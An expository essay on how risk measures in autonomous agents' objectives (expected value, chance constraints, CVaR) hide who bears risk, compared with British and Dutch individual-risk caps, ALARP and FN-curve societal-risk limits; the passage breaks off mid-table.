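# Who Bears the Risk: Individual, Societal and Distributional Risk in the Objectives of Autonomous Agents

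## What a measure of total harm leaves out

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective its designers gave it. Driverless cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots are examples. Many of these agents work among people and could injure or kill them. An exposed person is anyone the agent's actions could harm, whether or not they use the agent or benefit from it. A third party is an exposed person who neither runs nor uses the agent, such as a cyclist passing a driverless taxi.

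Two agents can cause the same total harm, on average and in the worst case, but distribute the risk differently. One may spread it across a whole town, while the other concentrates nearly all of it on the residents of one street. Engineers have good tools for limiting an agent's total risk, but the standard tools reduce harm to a single number that doesn't show who gets hurt. Regulators of hazardous industries faced a version of this problem long ago, and they set one kind of limit on the risk to any one person and another on accidents that kill many people at once.

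### Objectives and risk measures

The usual mathematical setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Chance affects every step (a child runs out, a sensor misreads), so one policy can lead to many different sequences of events, called trajectories. Each trajectory has a cumulative cost Z, the sum of the costs the agent incurs along the way. A policy therefore has a probability distribution of Z, and to compare policies, a designer has to reduce each distribution to one number. A rule for doing this is called a risk measure.

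The commonest is the expected value:

E[Z] = Σ z · P(Z = z)

This is the average cost over many repetitions. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the field's classic objective and then add a second requirement, that some measure of risk stay below a limit. The reason for the addition is that averages hide rare disasters. A cost of 1 every day and a cost of 1,000 on one day in a thousand have the same mean. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, make this complaint about limits on expected cost, which do not directly control the probability of events such as overloads and failures. They work instead with a chance constraint:

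P(Z > d) ≤ δ

This constraint allows the cost to exceed a limit d in at most a fraction δ of cases. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh et al., 2015) describes it as particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and roboticists still use it that way. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) extends a training method so that it can keep the probability of a collision during an episode below a chosen threshold, and tests it on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

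A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but ignores its size, and it leaves the agent free to use the full probability allowed. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents controllers that deliberately violate the constraint because doing so lowers the objective they minimize. In the simplest of its four test environments, under the standard formulation, trajectories that broke the constraint averaged 0.96 on that objective, while those that kept it averaged 16.38. If a violation means hitting somebody, the agent may hit people up to the allowed probability, and the constraint ignores who they are.

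The third measure, conditional value at risk or CVaR, does take account of size. It is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases, for example the worst 1%:

CVaR(Z) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[max(Z − ν, 0)] }

The minimising ν is the threshold where the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. Chow and colleagues, who credit the method of optimising CVaR to Rockafellar and Uryasev, used CVaR as a constraint on a learning agent, which had to minimise expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second, safety-related cost below a tolerance. More recently, *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) made CVaR the objective itself. In its test, a simulated robot crosses a grid and incurs a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater it enters. As the tail narrowed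 from all cases to the worst few, the learned policy switched to a longer route with fewer craters.

All of these measures are law-invariant. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, defined a measure ρ as law-invariant if ρ(X) = ρ(Y) whenever X and Y have the same probability distribution. He also showed that, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent law-invariant measure is a worst case over weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions. Coherence means, among other things, that combining two risks never makes the total greater than their sum. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, apply the definition to agents, noting that a law-invariant measure gives the same value to any two strategies with the same distribution of outcomes. They list expected value, mean-variance (the mean less a penalty for spread),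 CVaR and entropic risk (the logarithm of an average of exponentials) as law-invariant. The probability in a chance constraint is also law-invariant. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) describes risk-sensitive control in general as replacing the mean with a law-invariant function of the return.

Law invariance is hard to object to when Z is one investor's money, because the investor has no financial reason to prefer either of two portfolios that offer the same chances of the same profits. It becomes open to objection when Z is a sum over people.

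### The harm vector and its sum

Suppose n people are exposed to a risk, and let Xᵢ be the harm to person i in a given outcome. The harm vector is X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), and the total harm is the sum S = X₁ + … + Xₙ. If the only harm considered is death, each entry is 1 or 0 and S is the number of deaths. If a designer penalizes the agent by a fixed amount for each death, the agent's objective depends on S but not on which people die.

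No law-invariant measure of total harm, S, can recover who bears the harm. Rearranging the entries of the harm vector in an outcome assigns the same harms to different people but leaves their sum unchanged. If we do this in every outcome, even with a different rearrangement each time, S keeps the same distribution, so a law-invariant measure of S must return the same number. This is true whichever law-invariant measure the designer picks, however cautious it is.

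This limitation also applies to measures other than sums. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies public planners who allocate protection against disasters. It allows any symmetric way of combining individual losses, such as the sum or the largest single loss, where symmetric means that the result stays the same if people swap places. The paper assumes symmetry because it weights every individual equally, which is a respectable motive. Most people would think worse of an agent that counted some pedestrians for less than others.

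Weighting everyone equally does not justify ignoring how risk is concentrated. An impartial designer should be indifferent if Ann and Bob trade places in every outcome. But the argument above also permits rearrangements that vary from outcome to outcome, and these can shift harms that would have fallen on many different people onto Ann alone. An impartial measure can reflect this concentration. For example, the largest probability of death that any single person faces stays the same when Ann and Bob trade places, but rises when one of them takes on everybody's danger. A measure of total harm loses this information because it adds up the harms within each outcome before taking probabilities into account.

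A total can also hide harm to some people when it counts benefits to others as negative harm. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016), on the risk of a whole financial system, describes the cancelling of one institution's losses by another's profits as a major drawback of the plain sum. An agent's objective allows the same cancelling if it combines travellers' saved minutes and pedestrians' injuries in one total.

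A paper's objective sometimes doesn't fully capture the harm that motivates it. Muni and colleagues motivate their work partly with a treatment plan that improves average results but occasionally makes a "minority subpopulation" sicker. Their objective is the CVaR of one number, the return of the trajectory. How far this helps the minority depends on what a trajectory is. If each trajectory is the treatment of a single patient, drawn at random, the return is that patient's own outcome, so patients from the badly served group will appear in the tail, and the CVaR objective counts their outcomes. Even then, the measure would be the same whether or not the tail always held the same kind of patient. If a trajectory is a year of running a hospital, the return sums over all the patients, so the minority's losses affect the objective only as part of the hospital's total in its bad years.

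### Four policies for a hundred people

A measure of total harm can leave out a lot. For example, an agent operating around 100 people might have to follow one of four policies, each with 0.1 expected deaths.

- Policy A: one named person faces a 10% risk of death, and nobody else faces any.
- Policy B: a lottery picks one of the 100 people, with equal chances, and that person then faces the 10% risk.
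- Policy C: each person faces a 0.1% risk, independently of the others.
- Policy D: with probability 0.1% all 100 people die together, and otherwise nobody dies.

These cases are simplified, but each has a recognisable counterpart. A delivery robot that always takes the same blind corner past the same front door resembles A, and one that rotates its routes at random resembles B. Small, unconnected mishaps across a city look like C, while a software fault shared by every vehicle in a fleet looks more like D.

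| | A: named person | B: lottery | C: independent | D: all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability of at least one death | 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Probability of two or more deaths | 0 | 0 | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| CVaR of deaths, worst 1% of cases | 1 | 1 | 1.48 | 10 |

Under A and B, one person dies in 10% of cases, so every case in the worst 1% has one death, and the CVaR (the average over that 1%) is 1. Under D, all 100 people die in 0.1% of cases and nobody dies in the rest. Those cases make up a tenth of the worst 1%, so the CVaR is 100 × 0.1 = 10.

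Policy C needs more care because deaths come in whole numbers and the boundary of the worst 1% falls among the one-death cases. Oliveira (2026) gives a simple example of this problem in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*. A loss is 0 with probability 80%, 10 with probability 15% and 50 with probability 5%. The worst 10% of cases consists of the 5% with a loss of 50 and another 5% with a loss of 10, so the CVaR is 30. Averaging over every case with a loss of 10 or more would wrongly give 20, because those cases make up 20% of the distribution.

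Under C, the number of deaths follows a binomial distribution. Nobody dies in 90.48% of cases, one person dies in 9.06%, two die in 0.449%, and three or more die in 0.015%. The cases with at least two deaths fill 0.464% of the distribution, so the worst 1% takes in all of them plus 0.536% from the cases with one death. The first group contributes 0.00943 expected deaths and the second 0.00536. Their sum is 0.01479, and dividing by 0.01 gives 1.48. (The faulty shortcut would give 1.05.)

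Under both A and B, one person dies with probability 10% and nobody dies with probability 90%. Because the distributions of total harm are identical, every law-invariant measure ranks the two policies as equal, including expected value, variance, CVaR at any tail fraction and any chance constraint on the number of deaths. Yet the named person's risk is 10% under A and 0.1% under B. The figure for B is the risk before the draw; once the lottery has picked someone, that person faces 10%. How much a fair draw is worth to the person who loses it is a moral question that can't be settled by arithmetic. An agent that minimises total harm has no reason to choose B over A, and will choose A if doing so saves a few seconds.

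B, C and D all give each person a 0.1% risk, but they differ in how many people die together: never more than one under B, occasionally two or three under C, and all 100 under D. The expected value does not reflect this difference either. CVaR does if the designer picks a narrow enough tail. The average over the worst 10% of cases is exactly 1 death under all four policies, because that tail includes every case in which anyone dies. Over the worst 0.1%, the averages are 1, 1, 2.15 and 100 under A, B, C and D respectively.

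A chance constraint on total deaths can select or exclude the same policy, depending on which event the designer constrains. Of the four policies, only D, which kills everybody at once, meets the seemingly strict requirement that the probability of any death stay below 1%. If the requirement is instead that the probability of ten or more deaths stay below 0.01%, only D fails. Neither requirement distinguishes A from B, and no other limit on the number of deaths could.

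An agent's objective can therefore leave out who bears the risk, which is the difference between A and B, or how the harms cluster, which is the difference between B, C and D. A tail measure of total harm is useful for reflecting the clustering, but it cannot reflect who bears the risk, however cautious the designer makes it.

### Measuring each person's harm separately

The obvious repair is to apply the risk measure to each entry of the harm vector without summing the entries first. For a harm that either happens, with probability p, or does not, the CVaR over the worst fraction α is p/α, capped at 1, according to a formula in Kusuoka's paper. With α at 1%, this distinguishes policy A, where the named person has a CVaR of 1 and the other 99 people have 0, from B, C and D, where each of the 100 people has a CVaR of 0.1.

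Adding up these 100 numbers would be a mistake. They sum to 1 under A and to 10 under each of the other policies, so an agent that minimised the sum would choose A. This happens because a person's CVaR reaches its maximum of one death when their risk of death reaches 1%, and any further risk to that person leaves the sum unchanged. The designer could avoid this by using the largest of the 100 numbers or by setting a separate limit for each person. Lu and Yi's chance constraints already allow separate limits. Each constraint has its own cost, budget and permitted probability of violation, so a designer could write one for each person.

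The repair loses information about how deaths cluster. B, C and D give the same list of 100 identical numbers, so an agent that looked only at the list would be indifferent between B and D. Any measure that takes people one at a time has this limitation, not just CVaR, because the probability that Ann dies and the probability that Bob dies do not determine the probability that they die together.

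Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the point with three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough money to make two of them completely safe. If the planner protects two buildings and abandons the third, everyone knows beforehand that exactly one will collapse. If the planner divides the money equally, each building collapses with probability one third, but the number of collapses is no longer known. Exactly one building might always collapse, or all three might stand or fall together, with one earthquake in three destroying them all. Each building's risk is the same in both cases. Which case holds depends on the soil, the epicentre and how the buildings line up, all of which may be hard to estimate.

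In the example of the hundred people, when each person's risk is 0.1%, the CVaR of total deaths in the worst 1% of cases can range from 1 under policy B to 10 under policy D. It cannot exceed 10, because the expected number of deaths is only 0.1 and D already concentrates all of them in the worst 1% of cases. An agent that knew each person's risk exactly would therefore still be uncertain, by a factor of ten, about the average death toll in those cases. Nor could it tell policy A from policy B if it knew only the death tolls in the worst cases. An objective meant to respond to both individual risk and worst-case harm needs a measure of each.

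## Limits on the risk to any one person

Regulators of hazardous industries have limited each person's risk separately for decades. Their measure is individual risk, the probability that a hazard kills or seriously harms one particular exposed person, usually within a year. Most published limits count only deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering course text from Delft University of Technology, calculates individual risk as

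IR = P(accident) × P(death | accident)

where the second term is the chance that the person dies if the accident happens. Suppose a chemical tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting each year, and a burst would kill a particular neighbour one time in fifty. That neighbour's individual risk is 1 in 50,000 a year.

### Whose risk the number describes

The result depends heavily on whose risk the assessor calculates. The simplest version is the average risk in a population of n people. If pᵢ is person i's probability of death in a year, the average is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. The sum in brackets is the expected number of deaths, which is the same for policies A and B in the example of the hundred people, so the average is the same too.

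The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, faced this problem with domestic gas. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) puts the public's yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole population between 1994/95 and 1998/99. That is below the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple checks on heating systems and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

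HSE gives no separate figure for these tenants, but a hypothetical example shows how far the average could understate their risk. If 1% of the population lived in such homes and suffered half the deaths, their risk would be 50 times the average, or about 1 in 30,000, while everyone else's would be about 1 in 3 million. If one person in 151 bore all the risk, each of them could face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and the national average would still be 1 in 1,510,000. HSE says that societal concern overrode the averaged numbers in its response. An estimate of the tenants' own risk might have supported the same response.

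An assessor can avoid this by looking for the most exposed person, whose risk is the largest of the pᵢ. This is hard to do with real people. HSE objects that British law applies before anyone has been exposed to the hazard, that assessing everyone separately would cost a great deal, and that useful information would be hard to extract from so many assessments.

HSE therefore usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in some fixed relation to the hazard. Around a nuclear site, one such person might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Another might eat the greatest plausible quantity of the local food that the plant's discharges affect most, and a third might stay at the point of highest dose throughout a release in the worst weather. An assessor usually needs several such people to cover everyone, and inspectors then check that real people fall within the assumed profiles.

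This convention also keeps employers from lowering the assessed risk just by replacing workers. If a machine gives anyone who works beside it all year a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, an employer who replaces the worker every month cuts each worker's risk to 1 in 12,000 without making the machine any safer. The hypothetical full-year worker still faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. HSE gives dismissing and replacing workers as an example of what the convention is meant to defeat.

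The same convention complicates the comparison between policies A and B, because whether spreading a danger counts as an improvement can depend on how the assessor defines the hypothetical person. B looks a hundred times safer than A if that person lives in one particular house, but no safer if that person is whoever the lottery picks.

Dutch regulators calculate individual risk for a location. TU Delft defines this risk as the probability of death of an average, unprotected person who is always present there. Analysts can then draw contours of equal risk on a map, roughly circular around a chemical plant and stretched along the runway and flight paths at an airport. Planners can use the map without knowing who lives where, but it is less informative about people who move around. Somebody who lives beside one plant and works beside another accumulates risk from both, and somebody who is away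 all day faces less risk than the map shows for their home.

### Rights, costs and good practice

A regulator also has to decide how much individual risk to allow. HSE finds three "pure" criteria behind the rules that health, safety and environmental regulators use.

- An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It usually becomes a maximum risk that nobody may exceed, whatever the benefits.
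- A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a safety measure, such as statistical lives saved, with its net cost in money. The regulator can deliberately tilt the comparison towards safety.
- A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances.

HSE thinks equity, utility and technology criteria each work well in some settings but fail as universal rules. Equity criteria can lead to decisions based on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. Utility criteria leave out ethical considerations other than the balance of costs and benefits, and they set no upper limit on anyone's risk. Technology criteria can ignore cost altogether. Read strictly, they would require a furniture maker to have the same clean rooms as a medicines factory.

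HSE combines all three in its tolerability of risk framework, which it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and HSE essentially applies the equity criterion. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, meaning that society will live with them to secure benefits, provided that somebody controls them properly, whether or not everyone exposed has agreed. Risks in the lowest region are broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further measures unless they are reasonably practicable. Utility considerations predominate in the middle and lowest regions, and good practice is the minimum in all three regions.

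An operator whose risk is merely tolerable must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. In its guidelines for inspectors, HSE reads the judgment as requiring an operator to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator's ability to pay does not count. If several options pass the test, the operator must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

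HSE has no formula for "grossly", but it believes that the greater the risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit should be before an operator may reject a measure. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, gave rough values. An operator could reject a measure only if it cost at least 1 or 2 times its benefit where the risk was close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 times where the risk was close to unacceptable.

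This sliding ratio affects the distribution of risk. For example, halving the risk for 100 people who each face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 prevents 0.005 expected deaths a year, or 0.1 over twenty years. Halving it for 10,000 people who each face a yearly risk of 1 in a million prevents the same number. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-accident sites and has also been withdrawn, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so each improvement is worth about £165,000. But an operator might have to spend up to £1.65 million on the small, highly exposed group, and only £165,000 to £330,000 on the large one. Under an objective that counted only expected deaths, the two improvements would have equal value.

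### The limits and their standing in 2026

HSE includes numbers in the framework only for risks of death. It describes them as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense rather than as rigid benchmarks.

| Country and use | Who or what the limit covers | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, upper limit | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain, upper limit | Public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, broadly acceptable | Workers and public | 1 in a million |
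| Britain, HSE advises against | New housing near hazardous plants | Above 10 in a million |
| Britain, HSE does not object | New housing near hazardous plants | Below 1 in a million |
| Netherlands, limit | Homes and schools | 1 in a million |
| Netherlands, limit | Existing small offices | 1 in 100,000, aiming for 1 in a million |

The upper limit for the public is stricter than the one for workers because it covers people on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". TU Delft estimates that constant exposure to an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would shorten an average life by a little over three years. The loss would be 117 days at 1 in 10,000 and about a day at 1 in a million. HSE defends the 1 in a million figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. People already accept a risk of 1 in a million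 or more when they use gas and electricity or travel by air.

HSE uses the housing thresholds to advise planning authorities. It looks more closely at proposals where the risk is between 1 and 10 in a million, considering how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. Schools, hospitals and old people's homes have somewhat different criteria. The thresholds apply to the risk that a hypothetical resident receives a "dangerous dose, or worse", which need not be fatal, so they are not strictly comparable with the general limits on the risk of death. HSE can be strict here because refusing permission for an unbuilt house costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

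The British framework was still in use in 2026. HSE has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives, but in its current account of its regulatory approach it says that the framework and its principles "have not altered and are still relied on". This is good evidence for the three general limits but weaker evidence for the housing thresholds, which belong to HSE's separate planning advice. HSE is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, according to a notice updated in June 2025. TU Delft describes the Dutch limits as current policy in a text with an update note from January 2024, so their status in 2026 is less certain.

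Pressure for change in Britain has come mainly from the nuclear industry's costs. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argued that ministers, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it would convene an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework in nuclear work. The law firm Reed Smith reported in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* that the panel's deadline was June 2026 and that the government would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. A new definition would change how far below the limits operators must reduce risk, but not necessarily the limits themselves.

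### Whether a cap is a right to protection

The upper limits HSE uses are more conditional than its description of the equity criterion suggests. HSE describes unconditional rights, which each person would hold against everyone else, and forbids trading the protection away for benefits. Yet exceptional reasons can justify an activity in the unacceptable region, and HSE allows emergency services to take risks at that level briefly while saving lives. The cost of protection also matters. HSE may advise against building a house where the calculated risk is 1 in 50,000, while people already living near another plant at that level of risk are within the general limit for the public.

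HSE also says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because they are based on the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. Hazards that create such high individual risks also tend to cause wider concern, which often affects HSE's decisions far more than the limit does. The cap therefore doesn't account for most of the safety that people near British factories enjoy, though a right that is almost never needed could still be valuable, like a right against torture in a country where nobody practises it.

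Some of the evidence that risks rarely reach the limits should be read with caution. HSE cites death rates for 1999/2000 of 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These are well below 1 in 1,000, but they are averages over whole industries, and the gas figures show that some people can face a much higher risk than the average. HSE's figures don't rule out, for example, that one in thirteen workers in the agriculture group did all the dangerous work and suffered all the deaths, which would put the risk to each of them at about 1 in 1,000.

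The objection about unrealistic worst cases is that they can make a limit too strict. No real child stays in the nearest house all year, so a limit on that child's risk may force an operator to spend money that would save more lives elsewhere. HSE warns that such procedures can systematically overestimate risks and alarm the public. But a more realistic assessment requires assumptions about how people behave, and the operator gains if those assumptions are optimistic. Assuming the worst case also protects people with unusual lives, such as a housebound neighbour, whose risk would be underestimated if everyone were assumed to live an average life. How pessimistic the assumptions should be therefore depends partly on how much to spend on protecting such people, and choosing a limit does not settle that.

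### What a cap permits beneath it

Written as mathematics, a cap L on individual risk is a list of separate conditions:

pᵢ ≤ L for every person i

Each condition checks each person's risk against L without comparing it with anyone else's, so any distribution of risk passes if nobody's risk exceeds L. If L is 1 in 10,000, a designer may expose ten people out of a hundred to a risk of 1 in 10,000 each and the other ninety to none, or expose all hundred to 1 in 100,000 each. Both arrangements pass, with the same number of expected deaths. Exposing all hundred to 1 in 10,000 each also passes, although it leads to ten times as many expected deaths.

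A cap has this form because it aims to guarantee everyone a minimum level of safety rather than equal safety. To complain under the cap, a person needs to show only that their own risk is too high. The cap offers no remedy for the complaint that their neighbours are much safer, just as a minimum wage offers none to a worker whose colleague earns twice as much.

If the four policies' risks are yearly, the workers' limit of 0.1% excludes A, where the named person's risk is a hundred times that limit, and admits B if the assessor measures risk before the draw. No law-invariant measure of total harm could separate A from B in this way. C and D also just meet the limit, so the designer is still free to choose the policy that could kill everyone together. All four policies fail the public's limit of 0.01%.

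A cap on each person's risk also does not limit the total risk as more people become exposed. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a death through technical failure. With 1,000 such cars, 0.01 deaths are expected each year. With 10 million, 100 are expected, although the individual risk has not changed. Regulators therefore also look at the risk to the whole population, and HSE has a separate criterion for single accidents that kill 50 or more people.

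In the British system, much of the protection below the cap comes from the ALARP duty, which pushes everyone's risk down, and hardest for those near the limit. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites added that good practice was sufficient only if no group or individual faced a relatively high risk that was not ALARP. But none of this requires equal risks. If protecting one street is cheap and protecting another is very expensive, an operator can satisfy the duty and still leave the second street in much greater danger.

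An agent given the cap but not the ALARP duty would behave worse than a compliant factory. It would incur no penalty for any risk up to L, so, like the controllers described earlier, it would have a reason to use the full allowance wherever doing so saved time or money. A designer who borrows only the upper limit from HSE is borrowing the part of the framework that HSE itself says is seldom the deciding factor.

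### Moving risk from one person to another

Safety measures can reduce one person's risk by increasing somebody else's. In its guidelines on ALARP, HSE distinguishes cases where the same hazard causes both risks from cases where different hazards cause them.

If the hazard is the same, the operator subtracts the added risk from the benefit. HSE's example is a fan that protects workers by pumping fumes out of a building and towards the public. Suppose the fan cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10 workers, preventing 0.001 expected deaths a year, and raises it by 1 in a million for each of 500 neighbours, causing 0.0005. The net benefit is 0.0005 expected deaths prevented a year. It would be the same if the fumes reached only the five people in the nearest house and raised each person's risk by 1 in 10,000. Like the measures of total harm, subtraction therefore doesn't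 show who bears the risk.

Other parts of the framework limit the harm. If those five people faced no other risk from the site, their risk would be exactly at the upper limit for the public, and the operator could not add to it. The operator would also have to consider raising the outlet or filtering the fumes, and could refuse only if the cost were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In a note it has since withdrawn, HSE asked inspectors to consider workers and the public separately where appropriate, which would make it harder for a gain to one group to hide a loss to the other.

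A different rule applies if the measure creates a new hazard. For example, scaffolders may erect fans, which are projecting platforms that catch falling objects before they hit people below. Fans protect the public but expose the scaffolders to falls while they build them. HSE requires the employer to control each risk separately to the ALARP standard. It adds that the employer should not erect fans if the scaffolders' risk, once properly controlled, would still be greater than the public's.

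The withdrawn note for inspectors gave another example of workers taking on risk to reduce the risk to the public. An operator that replaces one bulk tank of a dangerous substance with drums reduces the danger to people outside the site but makes more work for the employees who change the drums. Under the note, inspectors had to weigh the employees' added risk against the neighbours' gain, but only to the extent that the operator controls it.

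Driverless cars make the line between the two rules hard to draw. A car that moves away from an oncoming lorry to protect its passenger may pass closer to a cyclist. If all collisions count as one hazard, HSE's rule would let the designer subtract the cyclist's added risk from the passenger's gain. If striking a cyclist is a separate hazard, the designer would have to reduce that risk separately, and could not justify the manoeuvre if it left the cyclist in more danger than it spared the passenger. HSE wrote the guidance for workplaces, where a transfer of risk usually happens once, when somebody installs a fan or changes a storage tank. A car can transfer risk many times in one journey.

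## Limits on accidents that harm many people at once

A cap on each person's risk allows both the lottery in policy B and policy D, which occasionally kills all hundred people at once. To treat the two differently, regulators use a second measure, societal risk. O'Donnell (2009) defines it as the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they harm, in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, an account of HSE's work on the subject.

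Some engineers define societal risk differently. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, define it as the number of deaths in an accident multiplied by the accident's yearly frequency. This gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is the same for B and D. O'Donnell's definition distinguishes B from D because it keeps the size of an accident separate from its frequency.

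### Drawing an FN curve

Societal risk is usually shown with an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose a chemical plant has four possible fatal accidents.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of at least this many deaths, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak at the loading bay | 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Fire | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
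| Explosion | 60 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

To find F, the analyst adds up the accidents' frequencies, starting with the largest accident. Only the toxic cloud kills 200 people, so F(200) is 1 in 100,000. The toxic cloud and the explosion both kill at least 60, so F(60) is 0.00001 + 0.00009, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the fire gives F(10), and adding the leak gives F(1). The curve is flat between these sizes; for example, F(11) equals F(60) because no accident on the list kills between 11 and 59 people. Analysts usually put both axes on logarithmic scales, since deaths and frequencies each range over several powers of ten.

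The plant's expected deaths are 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.0054 + 0.002, or 0.0254 a year. Adding F(1) through F(200) gives the same total, because an accident with 60 deaths contributes its frequency to 60 of the terms. An FN curve can therefore be used to find both the expected number of deaths and the sizes of accident they come from. At this plant, the leak and the fire account for about 70% of the expected deaths and the toxic cloud for 8%.

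An FN curve does not show who dies. If the risks in the four policies are yearly, A, B and C all have the same curve, with F(1) = 0.1 and F(2) = 0, even though A puts all the danger on one named person. C has this curve because an FN curve counts accidents, and two unconnected deaths in one year are two accidents. Only D's curve is different, with F = 0.001 from N = 1 to N = 100.

HSE has tried to restore some of the missing information with maps. O'Donnell describes a trial map that showed expected deaths per year for each hectare around a hazardous site, with squares above 0.01 in red. Planners could see where the danger was, but O'Donnell notes that sound limits for such a map are hard to define.

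### A large total and a large accident

In TU Delft's example, 10 million cars together cause 100 deaths a year, an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 per car. Each owner might well accept that risk, since the average Dutch resident already faces about 4 in 100,000 a year from traffic, but society may find 100 deaths a year unacceptable. Regulators therefore need to be clear about whether they are trying to limit the risk to each person or the total number of deaths.

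Suppose a part in a fleet of cars fails 100 times a year, and each failure kills one person. If F(N) is the expected number of accidents a year that kill at least N people, then F(1) is 100 and F(2) is zero, so a limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths would permit any number of these cars. Now suppose instead that the cars are safe except for a fault in their shared software, which occurs once in a hundred years and kills 10,000 people in a day. The expected number of deaths is still 100 a year, but F(10,000) is 0.01. The first fleet needs a more reliable part, while the second might need staggered updates so that a faulty one cannot reach every car at once.

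The software fault would kill the 10,000 people in thousands of separate collisions. Whoever applies an FN limit to the fleet has to decide whether to count these as one accident because they have a single cause. This question seldom arises at a chemical plant, where the victims of an explosion are in one place. If the collisions are counted separately, the worst thing the fleet could do would barely register as societal risk.

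### Limit lines in Britain and the Netherlands

A regulator can set a maximum frequency for every size of accident at once:

F(N) ≤ C/N^α for every N

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill anyone, and α controls how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line that slopes down more steeply when α is larger. An accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare when α is 1, which TU Delft calls risk neutral, and a hundred times as rare when α is 2. For any given N, the limit works like a chance constraint on accidents that kill at least N people.

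Britain began with one limit, under which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the government's judgment about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations threatened the people living nearby. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

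HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial installations where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether a chemical site should keep operating beside a housing estate. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for floods from a burst dam or crushes in a sports stadium. It may not be valid for a fleet of driverless cars either, since a fleet differs from the industrial installations at Canvey Island at least as much as a stadium does.

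HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites extended the point into a line with α = 1, as Nicholls and Smith explain. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the limit is F(N) ≤ 0.01/N. The chemical plant in the table just passes, because its curve touches the line at 1 and 10 deaths and stays below it elsewhere. Nicholls and Smith warn that engineers often compare a single scenario with the line, which is meant for a whole facility. Ten scenarios could each pass while the whole site exceeded the limit almost tenfold.

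The British societal limit seems to constrain more sites than the individual limits, which HSE says are rarely binding. O'Donnell reports that HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion. One likely reason is that HSE's advice on new housing considered the risk to a resident and the size of the proposed development, but not the number of people already living nearby. Each new estate could therefore pass even as the population within reach of one explosion kept growing. In 2009 HSE was testing ways to count the existing population at seven sites in three local authority areas.

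The Dutch line for hazardous sites had C = 0.001 and α = 2.

| Deaths, N | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² | British limit ÷ Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
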